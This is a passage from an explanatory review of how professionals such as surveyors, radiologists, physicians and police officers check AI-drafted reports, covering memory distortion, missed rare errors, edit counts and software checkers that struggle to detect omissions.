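In police reports, this problem is legal as well as psychological. In *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, Stanley (2024) agrees with the ACLU of Missouri that officers should give their own account before they see any video, to protect their memory of the event. Stanley adds that an officer's impression of whether someone was frightened or hostile may decide whether prosecutors bring charges.

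Stanley's second argument, which would hold even if human memory were perfect, is that an officer's account and a video are separate pieces of evidence, and each can expose mistakes in the other. If software writes the report from the video, the video is the only evidence and the report is a summary of it. An officer who made an unlawful search might also find a justification in background speech that the software picked up but the officer never heard. Less seriously, the surveyor's photograph may show a slipped tile that she never noticed, and the signed report will present it as something she found on inspection.

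Defenders of the software can reply that recordings also save details. Stanley accepts that officers miss things that are obvious on video, as the Oklahoma City sergeant did with the colour of a suspect's car. A recording also preserves exact words long after an officer has forgotten them, and the blanks in some police drafts can prompt officers to add facts that would otherwise go unrecorded. The 1978 experiments offer some support, because students remembered the correct sign better when their questionnaire mentioned it than when it mentioned no sign. A mostly accurate draft may therefore refresh more memories than it distorts, although the reader can't tell which memories have been refreshed and which distorted.

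This reply is a good reason to use the video, but not to read the draft first. An officer can dictate an account, then check it against the recording and keep both versions. Stanley proposes a similar method, in which software transcribes and tidies the officer's spoken account and the department preserves the audio. This takes longer than editing a finished draft, and the tools are sold mainly as a way to save time.

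Writing down observations before reading the draft may not protect the memory of them. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* found no significant difference in how much misinformation affected people who had already been tested on an event and people who had not, contrary to some earlier findings. The radiologists in Pesapane's study also gave up correct readings they had already made. Writing first still helps because the account stays on paper after the memory has changed. A surveyor who listed "roof void, hatch painted shut" before opening the draft can still find that line a month later, whatever she now remembers about the timbers.

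### When errors become rare

People tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes the experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues that made this effect widely known. Participants missed 7% of targets when a target was present in 50% of trials, 16% when it was present in 10%, and 30% when it was present in 1%.

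*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) explains that when targets are rare, the main change is in how much evidence people want before they say a target is there. The targets themselves are no harder to see. People who expect a target to be absent ask for more evidence, so they miss more targets and usually raise fewer false alarms. A leading theory adds a second threshold, the time people are prepared to search before they give up. In a survey, the first threshold would lead the surveyor to read "dry and sound" and decide that it is probably fine, and the second would lead her to stop checking at page twelve.

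The effect also appears in real clinical work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases were cancers. The hospital's radiologists had missed a much higher share of the same cancers during normal screening. Radiologists in a special session may also concentrate harder, so rarity might not explain the whole difference.

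Better drafting software will make errors rarer, and reviewers may then miss a larger share of those that remain. Suppose that a set of drafts contains 1,000 statements and 100 are wrong. If Wolfe's rates applied to statements, a reviewer would miss 16% of the errors, or 16. If better software cut the errors to ten, she would miss 30%, or three. Errors in the drafts would fall by a factor of ten, but errors that reach the client would fall by a factor of only about five. The reviewer would catch seven errors instead of 84 for the same amount of reading, so her check may no longer be worth its cost under Lijo's rule. The remaining errors may also be the most plausible ones, which would make her miss still more of them.

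This also affects how to interpret the planted-error experiments. Half the reports Shen's radiologists checked contained errors, and they would probably have missed a larger share of the errors if only one report in fifty had contained any.

A second reviewer may help less than one would hope. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of them, and majority votes missed even more. If each person is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the majority of three is right with probability

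*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*),

which is lower than *p* whenever *p* is below one half. A surveyor's office would normally correct an error if either of two reviewers found it, so it would not face that particular problem. Two reviewers who each missed 51% independently would both miss only about 26%. But people who have seen the same run of clean drafts are likely to relax in the same way and miss the same things, which makes the true figure higher.

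The rarity effect may not be strong for drafts. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on road hazards and blood cells in which people became more reluctant to report rare targets only if someone told them after each answer whether they were right. A surveyor rarely gets such feedback. If she signs a report that includes an invented smoke-alarm test, she will probably never hear about it. But the radiologists in the hospital study presumably got little immediate feedback either, and they still missed more cancers when cancers were rare.

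### What might help reviewers

Researchers tested the remedies below on images or on memories of filmed events, not on report drafts. Acosta's radiology pilot used highlighting on drafts but did not compare it with a screen without highlighting.

Pesapane's team recommends that radiologists record an unaided reading before they see the AI's advice, although the team's results give little sign that this helps people resist wrong advice. The recommendation still makes sense if someone later compares the two readings and asks about every difference. Without that comparison, the radiologist has done extra work and may still agree with the AI.

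Warnings have mixed results. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* reports that the misinformation effect was significantly smaller when people were warned after reading the false information. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review for sonographers, cites an experiment with chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice even though the researchers had told them the system was unreliable. The results may differ because a witness who learns that an account contained mistakes can fall back on memory, while a clinician who learns only that a system is unreliable still doesn't know which advice to reject.

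A stated error rate, which Lijo tested only on AI reviewers, has the same limitation. It might persuade a surveyor to check for an hour instead of ten minutes, but she would still need her list of findings to know where to look. A warning about the specific kind of error to expect, such as inspection results for places nobody entered, would be more useful.

Many of these researchers recommend training, but the mammography experiments described here did not test it. Dratsch's design illustrates how training can backfire, since it began with ten correct suggestions to make the radiologists trust the system. A firm that tries out a drafting tool on a few modern flats with no defects might accidentally build the same trust in its surveyors. In an editorial that Hall describes, the radiologist Paola Clauser adds that people used to good performance may overlook a decline after a software update.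 She recommends regularly testing the system on each institution's own cases.

Practice with many errors and immediate answers has better support. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people on a platform where users compete to label medical images. Of the cells that needed labels, 20% were cancerous. The researchers mixed in cells with known answers, gave people feedback on those, and made either 20% or 50% of them cancerous. People who got the 50% mix missed fewer cancerous cells among those that needed labels, but they also raised more false alarms. Caruso and colleagues similarly report that a short burst of frequent targets with feedback made people readier to report targets in a longer search afterwards, where targets were rare. A firm could copy this by giving a surveyor two or three practice drafts full of planted errors, with the answers, before she reviews her own.

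The extra false alarms would do less harm in a survey than in cancer screening. A surveyor who doubts a correct line about the gutter spends a minute looking for the photograph, whereas a woman who gets a false alarm after a mammogram has to come back for more tests. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known test cases did not improve sensitivity over the simpler method of having two people read each mammogram.

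Highlighting had the largest effect in the six-reader mammography experiment. When heatmaps showed which parts of the image had influenced the AI, the radiologists followed wrong advice in 17.8% of cases instead of 36.1% if they saw the advice first, and in 17.2% instead of 33.9% if they saw it second. These figures may overstate the benefit. If the radiologists went through the phases in the order reported, the heatmap phase came last, so practice may account for part of the gain. The researchers had also altered the AI's recommendations, presumably without changing the heatmaps, so a radiologist could notice that the two didn't match. When the AI itself makes a mistake, the heatmap may support it.

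The nearest equivalent in a survey draft would be a link from each statement to the note or photograph behind it. The statement that the roof timbers are sound would have no link, or would link to a note about a painted hatch, and either should make the surveyor stop. The links would not reveal the missing damp reading, and neither would any other check that starts from the draft. Extra marks also take time to read. In the Nottingham study, the median reading time rose from 25 seconds for mammograms with no prompts to 34 seconds for those with four or more.

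## What happens to drafts in everyday use

Everyday work rarely shows what share of errors professionals catch, because nobody has a list of the errors in the drafts. Organisations may still have the draft, the signed text, the time it took to produce and any later corrections. Hospitals have these records for thousands of documents that clinicians signed or sent while other patients were waiting, so the conditions are closer to those of a surveyor's working day.

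### What an edit count can show

The vendor of the AI scribe at UC Davis compared its drafts with the physicians' finished notes and counted every word they added, deleted or replaced. Because of technical problems, Taylor gives note-by-note results for only 960 of the 7,545 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) unchanged. One physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words, and another changed 69.3%.

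The 143 unedited notes may have been correct, or the physicians may have signed them without reading them. The edit count would be zero either way. Physicians found fault with 32% of the 356 drafts they rated. If 15 of every 100 notes went unread and were no better than average, about five would put an error in a patient's record, compared with none if the physicians had read all 15 and left them unedited because they were correct.

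A high edit count is also hard to interpret. Physicians edited about 85% of the notes. If those notes had errors as often as the rated ones, physicians edited more than half of all notes without finding anything wrong, presumably to change the wording or layout.

Counting words also gives every word the same weight. If the surveyor changes "12 mm" to "2 mm" in a 5,000-word report, she corrects a serious error by altering 0.02% of the text. Rewriting an accurate paragraph about the garden wall may alter 2% without correcting anything. Biro's message experiment showed that people can also edit a flawed draft without removing the flaw.

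Taylor recommends monitoring how many notes physicians edit heavily or not at all, as an early sign that they are reviewing less carefully. A trend is more useful than a single figure because it compares each physician with their own past habits. But edits also fall when the software improves, so a manager who sees the median edit rate drop from 9% to 4% would still have to check some notes against the recordings to find out why.

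### Radiograph reports at Northwestern

Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, also counted edits and had other radiologists judge the signed reports. Their software drafted reports on plain X-rays at Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system in Illinois. Radiologists who chose the AI template found the draft ready in their usual reporting software and edited it there.

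The researchers compared 11,980 reports that began as AI drafts between November 2023 and April 2024 with an equal number that the same radiologists had written just before they first used the tool. Both sets had the same mix of chest and other X-rays. The average time per report fell from 189.2 seconds to 159.8, a saving of 15.5%. The margin of error was 21.5 seconds, so the true saving could be anywhere from 8 to 51 seconds. Radiologists who never used the tool showed no clear change in reporting time over the period, which makes it less likely that everyone was getting faster.

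The radiologists saved this time while still editing the drafts. The number of word changes equaled 31% of the draft's length in the median chest X-ray report and 63% in the median report on other X-rays. Yet the researchers found no evidence that the time saved differed between the two kinds of report. So the amount of editing seems to be a poor guide even to how much time a draft saves.

Huang and colleagues judged the quality of the signed reports in two ways. They first counted addenda, the corrections that radiologists attach to reports after signing them, and found 16 for the earlier reports and 17 for the AI-assisted ones. With counts this small, the true rate could have halved or doubled. Both counts also omit errors that nobody noticed after signing.

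The second was a peer review of 800 signed reports, half of them AI-assisted. The reviewers didn't know who had signed a report or whether AI had drafted it, and they never rated their own. They scored each report from 1, if they disagreed with most of it, to 4, if all the findings were appropriately reported. Whether a report scored 2 or 3 depended on whether the disagreement was about a critical finding, meaning one that would change the patient's immediate treatment. Reviewers had to look at the X-ray to judge the findings, so the scores reflected accuracy as well as prose. They found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI-assisted reports and the earlier, unassisted ones, or in how often the reports contained omissions or extraneous content.

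This is the best evidence here that AI drafts need not make signed reports worse. Its main weakness is that a modest increase in serious errors could have gone unnoticed. The reviewers were unanimous on only 61.4% of the reports, so the scores were noisy. If 5% of ordinary reports had a critical mistake, researchers making a simple comparison of two sets of 400 reports would usually detect a rise to 10% but miss a rise to 7%.

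The peer review can't show how many errors the radiologists corrected, because nobody counted the errors in the drafts. The radiologists may have fixed many errors, or the drafts may have had few to begin with.

The researchers also tested whether the drafts could give early warning of a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in 97,651 X-rays, without showing the alerts to clinicians. The signed reports included 33 urgent and unexpected cases, of which the system had flagged 24. In the other nine, the radiologist had recorded a collapsed lung, usually as "small", "suspected" or "uncertain", while the AI draft stated that there was no significant one. Most of these nine were probably not corrections, because only a limited group of radiologists could use the drafts at the time and the others would not have seen the draft they contradicted. The researchers judged the drafts against the signed reports,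 so a collapsed lung that both the draft and the radiologist missed would not count as an error.

Radiologists at Northwestern also chose when to use a draft, and may have done so more often for simpler X-rays. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* avoids this problem because two junior radiologists reported separately on every patient's images, one starting from an AI draft and the other without one. A senior radiologist then revised and finalised the reports. The AI-assisted juniors averaged 4.36 for report quality, and the others averaged 4.12. This small difference favours the drafts, at least for juniors whose work a senior will check.

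The Northwestern group has since studied 52,230 CT scans. In *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time*, Carey previews a conference talk where the group reported an efficiency gain of nearly a quarter.

### The drafts that clinicians keep

Clinicians answering patients' messages can discard the AI draft and write their own reply. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,570 messages to Stanford clinics from late 2024 and early 2025. Clinicians had used 132 of the drafts and discarded 1,438. An automated checker found 36 errors in the used drafts, or 0.27 per draft, and 989 in the discarded ones, or 0.69 per draft.

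Both figures count errors in the drafts as the software wrote them, before any clinician edited them. The difference between them shows that clinicians tended to use the better drafts, not that they removed 60% of the errors. The figures don't show how many of the 36 errors clinicians corrected before pressing send, which could be all of them or none.

Clinicians may not have been choosing drafts for their accuracy, and part of the gap could exist even if they noticed no errors. A simple question about an appointment is easier for software to answer, and the draft is more likely to be usable without edits.

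Used and discarded drafts also differed in the kinds of error they contained. Incomplete answers were 8.0 percentage points less common in used drafts, and details from the wrong patient's record were 2.4 points less common. A few subtler errors were more common in used drafts, including failures to escalate care (by 1.1 points), where the patient needed more urgent attention than the reply suggested, and departures from clinical guidelines (by 0.9 points).

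Chen and colleagues had expected this pattern. An obvious flaw puts a clinician off a draft, while a missing warning gives them no reason to reject it. But the increases are tiny. If the percentages are shares of drafts, 1.1 points of 132 drafts is one or two messages, which could easily be chance. The result is therefore only weak evidence that subtle errors get past clinicians more easily.

The figure of 0.27 errors per draft also makes errors sound more widespread than they were. Across the whole sample, the checker found 1,025 errors in only 307 messages, an average of more than three in each. If errors clustered the same way in the used drafts, the 36 errors were in about 11 drafts, or one in twelve.

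The checker was not very reliable. When a physician reviewed 100 of the messages, the checker's list of errors exactly matched the physician's for only 50. The physician found errors in 57 messages and the checker found them in 36. The physician also flagged more problems with clinical reasoning, while the checker flagged more problems with clarity and style. If the checker tends to miss subtle clinical errors, and the used drafts contain relatively more of those, the true gap between used and discarded drafts is smaller than it appears.

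Being able to discard AI text protects a surveyor less than it protects these clinicians, who discarded more than nine drafts in ten. She can delete the paragraph on the roof void and write her own, but if she rejected nine-tenths of the draft, she would have little reason to use the software.

### Edits that don't correct anything

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated how much work AI-drafted replies to patient messages would create. They drew on about 146,000 patient messages and clinicians' replies from Dartmouth Health, a largely rural hospital system in New England, and used several hundred exchanges for testing. They had language models draft replies and compared each draft with what a clinician had written, but did not observe anyone editing the drafts.

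A judging model looked for each sentence of the clinician's reply in the draft. Suppose the clinician wrote four sentences, the draft has eight, and two match. Two of the eight draft sentences can stay, so the precision is 0.25. Two of the clinician's four sentences are already there, so the recall is 0.5. The score combines the two:

2 × 0.25 × 0.5 ÷ (0.25 + 0.5) ≈ 0.33.

Seegmiller and colleagues interpret a score of 0.33 as a 33% reduction in editing. The best models scored 0.25 and 0.26. One clinician's reply, used as a draft for another clinician, scored 0.24.

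By this measure, a competent colleague's reply would need about as much editing as the best AI draft. This presumably doesn't mean that three-quarters of the colleague's reply was wrong, since clinicians differed in what they chose to include. Some, for example, thought that advice on what to do if symptoms changed would burden the patient more than it helped. Two surveyors who had both seen the cracked gutter would also describe it differently, and if one edited the other's text, the software would record dozens of edits even though none of them corrected an error.

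The measure probably overstates how much clinicians would edit, because it assumes that they insist on what they would have written without a draft. A clinician given a reasonable draft may accept sentences they would not have thought of, which saves time but can also lead them to accept errors.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), a press release on the same research, goes further than the paper by stating that physicians may spend longer editing drafts than writing replies themselves. The researchers did not measure time, and the release lists that as future work. Tim Burdick, a family physician on the team, guesses that a draft would help substantially only if physicians had to edit less than 30% of it. The radiologists at Northwestern saved time while editing more than that, although a short message to a patient is quicker to write from scratch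 than a radiology report.

Comparing drafts with clinicians' replies is more useful for finding omissions. Questions about symptoms appeared in 36% of clinicians' replies, but in only 2% of replies from models without special instructions or training. Dartmouth gives the example of a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who had constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the medication might require a change in diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. Nothing in the draft contradicted her message, so checking it for false statements would probably not have revealed the missing question.

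### Who removed the errors from dictated notes

Doctors were correcting machine-written drafts long before language models. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) studied one such system in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*. A physician dictated a note, speech-recognition software typed it, a professional transcriptionist edited the text, and the physician reviewed and signed it.

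The researchers had all three versions of 217 notes by 144 physicians and the original audio. They carefully transcribed each recording themselves and compared every version with the transcript. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care, including indirectly through billing or a lawsuit.

| Version | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors | All errors |
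|---|---|---|---|
| Speech-recognition draft | 138 (63.6%) | 468 | 8,161 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 | 461 |
| Signed by the physician | 17 (7.8%) | 21 | 328 |

This study is the source of the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% in the share of notes with significant errors, which O'Kane and colleagues cite as the effect of human review. Most of the fall happened before the physicians saw the text. Transcriptionists cleared the significant errors from 106 notes, and physicians cleared them from 15 more. Counted individually, transcriptionists removed 427 of 468 errors (91%), and physicians removed 20 of the remaining 41 (49%). These are net figures, since reviewers can also introduce errors.

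Physicians are not necessarily worse reviewers than transcriptionists. The transcriptionists worked on text full of nonsense such as "cereal" for "serial", and correcting it was their whole job. The physicians reviewed the text after those corrections, often much later. The median time from the transcript's return to the physician's signature was more than 23 hours, and one note was signed after 146 days. The physicians also concentrated on the errors that mattered, removing about half of the significant ones but only 27% of the others.

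Some physicians can't have read their drafts very closely before signing them. Transcriptionists marked unintelligible words with question marks and a blank for the physician to fill in. Sixteen signed notes (7.4%) still had these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. Another signed note recorded a "grown mass" where the physician had said "groin mass".

The physicians added information to 59 notes, deleted it from 37 and made stylistic changes to 71. A hospital that had only the edit log might have taken these edits for thorough checking.

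With an AI scribe there is usually no transcriptionist, so the clinician is the only person who reads the draft before it is signed. If the physicians had removed 49% of the 468 errors in the raw text, about 240 would have reached the signed notes. They would probably have removed more, because many of the raw errors were easy to spot. But AI scribes produce fluent text, so their errors may be more like the 41 left for the physicians than the 427 the transcriptionists removed.

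The study is a limited guide to newer tools. It checked the notes against the dictation, so it could not detect a finding that the physician never mentioned. The two people who marked the errors each missed about a fifth of those the other found, even though they were comparing the notes with a careful transcript. The count may therefore omit some errors that remained in the signed notes.

Even so, the study comes closer than the others here to measuring error detection in everyday use, because the researchers compared both the draft and the signed text with the source. A surveying firm could do the same with 20 inspections if it kept the surveyor's dictation, the first draft and the signed report. It would check both texts against the dictation, then count how many of the draft's errors remained in the signed report.

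### Police reports rated without the video

Axon, which sells Draft One, tested the quality of police reports without comparing them with the source. For its *Study Overview*, 24 outside experts in law enforcement, criminal law, and equity and inclusion rated 118 narratives without knowing which had begun as AI drafts. Officers had written 59 of the narratives alone, and the other 59 were AI drafts that officers had edited and submitted. Two experts rated each narrative from 1 to 5 on five qualities. Axon first reported 120 narratives, then corrected the number because it had excluded one from each group.

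| Quality | Officer only | Draft One |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 3.73 | 3.83 |
| Neutrality | 4.12 | 4.13 |
| Objectivity | 4.11 | 4.12 |
| Terminology | 3.97 | 4.20 |
| Coherence | 3.75 | 4.05 |

Axon calls the differences in terminology and coherence significant, with p-values of 0.033 and 0.019. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two groups were really the same. Axon tested five qualities, so a strict correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below 0.01, which neither result meets. The two groups of narratives also described different incidents, which could account for some of the difference.

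A larger problem is that accuracy wasn't one of the five qualities, and the experts could not have judged it from the text alone. The draft in the Australian case falsely stated that a person had threatened a woman's life. That statement is clear, grammatical and free of opinion, and it makes the account seem more complete, so an expert without the footage would have had no reason to mark the draft down.

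A report rated high on "completeness" can still leave things out. An expert can notice that a narrative never identifies the victim, but not that it omits a second witness whom only the officer saw and the camera recorded. Axon credits the software's calibration with keeping the narratives "factual and reliable", but the experiment did not test this. The ratings support the narrower claim that AI-assisted reports read at least as well as reports that officers write alone.

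An independent study, described in Davis Vanguard's *ACLU Study Reveals AI Police Reports Undermine Accuracy* (2026), had a less favourable result. The 92 senior officers who took part could not reliably tell AI-assisted reports from others. They rated the AI-assisted reports significantly lower for accuracy (p = 0.038), though this result is statistically no stronger than Axon's. Unless the officers could compare the reports with recordings of the incidents, their ratings also measure how accurate a report seemed, not necessarily how accurate it was.

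*Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026) tested a different risk, the effect of an AI-generated report on people's memory of an incident. Unlike an officer correcting a draft, the 432 participants had read about the incident rather than witnessed it.

Other independent research on police tools has mostly measured time. ACLU of Oregon quotes a summary by a researcher named Adams, whose 2024 study found that Draft One saved no time. The summary also cites a 2025 study in which another AI tool added 18.5 minutes per incident. Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* reports that officers who used Draft One nevertheless felt more efficient, and that a 2024 trial in Anchorage, Alaska, led to similar conclusions. Axon replied that its figures come from the experience of many agencies.

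In the same article, Matt Barter, a co-author of Adams's study, suggests that the time probably went on verifying and correcting drafts, and on data entry that the software can't do. Officers may have felt faster because there was "a lot less thinking to do". If so, an officer who feels they saved time hasn't necessarily checked the draft properly, and may even have checked it less.

Officers do notice some obvious errors. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* quotes emails from police in an Indiana town about Form One, a simpler Axon product that fills in forms. It got names and number plates wrong even when people had stated them clearly on camera. One officer wrote that a form he used to complete in 30 seconds now took three minutes. These complaints come from a single department, but they suggest that a poor draft can take more time than it saves even when the officer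 catches its errors.

None of these police studies shows how many errors officers corrected before submitting a report. That number may be hard to establish for Draft One, because the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found no meaningful way to audit how officers use it.

The studies also don't cover home surveys, engineering inspections or social workers' case records. A surveyor's experience may fall somewhere between the radiologist's and the officer's. The radiologists at Northwestern had the X-ray in front of them and finished sooner, while officers using Draft One had to add what the microphone missed and saved no time. A surveyor with full notes and labelled photographs can check a draft almost as directly as a radiologist can. If she has mostly a recording of what she said aloud, she will have to fill in the gaps from memory and may lose any time the draft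 saved.

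## Software that flags conflicts between draft and record

A full two-way check of the invented survey took about an hour, so a program that did even part of it would be useful. Suppose the surveyor noted and photographed a crack and a loose bracket on the north gutter. One draft puts the crack on the south gutter, and another mentions the bracket but leaves out the crack. Both correctly rate the gutters amber. Four kinds of checking software would treat these drafts differently.

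| Method | Input | Output | Crack moved to the south gutter | Crack left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Ratings, attachments, required fields | A missing item | No flag if a photograph is attached | No flag if a photograph is attached |
| Contradiction check | The draft | Two passages that disagree | Flag only if another passage has the north gutter | Flag only if another passage mentions the crack |
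| Source links | The draft and the field record | A note, photograph or recording beside each statement | The linked note has "N gutter" | No statement to link |
| Comparison by a second model | The draft and the field record | A verdict, a score or a list of problems | Flag fairly likely | Flag unlikely |

### Rules about the form of a report

A fixed rule tests for something a programmer has specified in advance, such as whether every element rated amber or red has a photograph. Home.co.uk's *RICS Standards Check*, a commercial tool for surveyors, applies this rule. In its main example, which concerns a gutter, the software flags the section on rainwater goods because it is rated 2 (amber) but has no photograph. The flag disappears when the surveyor attaches one.

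The rule counts photographs without checking what they show, so a picture of the wrong gutter would satisfy it. It also ignores green ratings, which means the surveyor needs evidence to report a cracked gutter but not to keep the invented line about sound roof timbers.

In the vendor's walk-through, a surveyor raises his report's compliance score from 78% to 100% in six minutes. He attaches a photograph, expands a thin section on legal matters and rewrites a sentence that began "I recommend". None of these changes makes the report match the house more closely, so a firm shouldn't treat the score as a measure of accuracy. Home.co.uk says the check takes about 30 seconds but gives no detection rate or false alarm rate.

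### Contradictions inside the draft

The same tool also compares parts of a report with each other. For example, it flags a summary that describes a property as generally in reasonable condition when the damp-proof course has the worst rating. This check uses only the draft, so it would catch the misplaced crack if the summary page still referred to the north gutter, but not if the draft had "south" throughout.

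Shen and colleagues measured how well a language model, DeepSeek-R1, finds such errors. It read the same 100 emergency radiology reports as their twelve radiologists, with the same 64 planted errors and no scans. It found 39 errors (60.9%) with written instructions alone and 54 (84.4%) when the instructions included six worked examples. The higher count exceeded that of every resident and attending radiologist and equaled that of one of the four senior radiologists. The model raised false alarms on 5% of the reports.

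The examples helped most with omissions. DeepSeek-R1 found three of the 12 without them and all 12 with them. But these omissions were mostly mismatches between two sections of a report, so the missing fact often still appeared elsewhere in it. If a draft never mentions the gutter crack, a contradiction check can't detect the omission.

The model was less precise on 800 real reports than in the planted-error test, where 91.5% of its flags were correct. It flagged 207 of the real reports, and two senior radiologists confirmed errors in 117 of those (56.5%). Some of this drop is expected, because ordinary reports contain fewer errors. Most of the serious false alarms were suggestions to add unimportant details to the conclusion. Of the 90 false alarms, 17 still led to a possible improvement in the report.

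These results don't give a detection rate for ordinary work, because Shen and colleagues do not report how many errors remained in the 593 unflagged reports. They also call the 800 reports "unverified" in one place and "verified" in another, so it is unclear whether a human reviewer had already missed the 117 errors.

Litvak (2026) tested reviewing software on a similar task in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* A reviewer of a scientific paper usually has the finished text but did not see the experiment. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set was too easy, so Litvak also deleted key sentences from later versions. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93.

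All seven errors that no system found were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the details of the study's preregistration (a public plan filed in advance) and the statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the researchers reported only the results that suited them. None of the systems flagged this, although Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would have asked about it.

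Running the same model three times found no additional errors, but different models often found different ones. A firm might gain more from adding a second developer's model than from rerunning the first, though it would have to deal with false alarms from both. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper, and found 71 planted errors. Litvak did not measure how many of the other comments were correct.

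### A source beside each statement

With source links, the reviewer judges whether the draft conflicts with the record. The software gives every note, photograph and stretch of recording an identifier, then attaches the relevant identifiers to each statement in the draft. Axon's *Draft One* offers police a simpler version, showing the draft, transcript and video in a single view.

A surveyor who clicks on "the south gutter is cracked" and sees her note "N gutter cracked" can correct the draft in seconds. If the link opens only a close-up photograph of the crack, she may accept the wrong location.

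In *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting*, Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026) propose a system that would link statements in a radiology report to measurements, image regions and earlier scans. They have not tested it on patients' reports. They point out that links work best for abnormal findings and measurements, because a statement that something is normal may not correspond to a specific object in the record. Such statements would have to rely on template defaults, consistency checks and the radiologist's own review.

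That is a serious weakness for surveys, since "timbers dry and sound" is a normal finding and may well have come from a template. If many correct statements about sound walls and working windows have no link either, the surveyor will soon stop treating a missing link as a warning. She could avoid this by recording normal results as well as defects. The software could then link the draft to notes such as "rear wall checked, no cracks", and an unlinked line about the roof void would stand out. The inspection would take longer.

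### A second model with the field record

The most flexible method is to give another language model the draft and the field record and ask it to find problems. In August 2026, Fox and colleagues published a benchmark to test how well this works. It contains 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with a correct note and a copy with one error.

They first extracted the facts from the transcript of a consultation and repaired the clinician's note until it covered those facts. Then they made one change per pair, adding or altering something in 202 pairs and removing a fact in 298. Removing a fact completely was difficult because the notes repeated information. Of 126 attempts, only 71 passed a check that the fact was gone and the note still read naturally.

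The automated checkers scored both notes in a pair without knowing which one was flawed. The measure of success was

share of pairs in which the flawed note scored lower + half the share of ties,

so guessing would give 0.5. Fox and colleagues tried eight designs. Some checked only whether the transcript supported the note, while others also looked for missing information. They gave either a yes/no verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and they did so either once or eight times.

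On added or altered content, the eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94. On omissions they scored between 0.50 and 0.63. Even the best design gave both notes the same score in 41% of the omission pairs and gave the flawed note a lower score in 43%, which works out at

0.43 + 0.41 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.63.

In the remaining 16%, it preferred the note with the missing fact.

A surveyor has only one draft and no correct version to compare it with, so she needs a checker that can judge a single text. None of the eight designs was good at catching omissions this way. Two flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with a missing fact, but they also flagged about 32% of the correct notes. The design that did best on pairs flagged 8.3% of the flawed notes and 6.5% of the correct ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

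Changing the instructions made little difference. The researchers also tested the checker in their own commercial product, whose prompt included the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line reduced detection from 16.4% to 13.1%, and replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised detection to 25.6%. The false alarm rate was 12.1% with all three versions. They then used software to search for better prompts, but none of its improvements held up on consultations it had not used in the search.

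Models probably catch altered statements more easily than omissions because an altered statement gives them a passage to compare with the transcript. Fox and colleagues cite AbsenceBench, an earlier test in which models had both an original document and an edited copy. The models were good at finding insertions but much worse at finding deletions. AbsenceBench attributes this to the way language models relate pieces of text to one another, since a gap contains no text to relate. This weakness may be specific to software, since the physicians in Biro's message experiment caught omissions about as often as other errors.

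### Asking about one fact at a time

The remedy is to replace "Is anything missing?" with narrower questions. One model, without access to the note, lists the facts in the transcript, about 39 per consultation. A second step removes duplicates and unsupported items, then grades the remaining facts by importance. The checker then looks for each fact in the note and records whether it is present, partly present or absent. For the survey, one question would be whether the draft mentions a crack in the north gutter.

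How the software combines the answers also matters. If it scores each note by the share of facts covered, one missing fact out of about 38 barely changes the score. Correct notes averaged 95.3%, and notes with an omission averaged 92.9%. Fox and colleagues got better results from a rule that flagged a note if any critical fact was absent. The rule caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission, and 39.7% when the missing fact was critical. It also flagged 2.7% of the correct notes.

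A single prompt that tells the model to list the facts and then check them did better on detection. The automated search wrote this prompt, which worked well only when the model could reason at length before answering. It caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the correct ones. It cost about five cents per note, compared with 45 cents for the multi-step version.

The cheaper method returns only a score, which doesn't show what is missing. A surveyor whose draft scored nine out of ten would have to check the whole report again. The multi-step version returns the missing fact, its importance, and a quote of the passage in the transcript. If it flagged the gutter crack, she could fix the draft in a minute.

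In ten cases where the multi-step checker and the best ordinary design disagreed, a physician who didn't know which answer came from which agreed with the multi-step checker every time. However, ten cases is a small sample, and the physician was one of the researchers.

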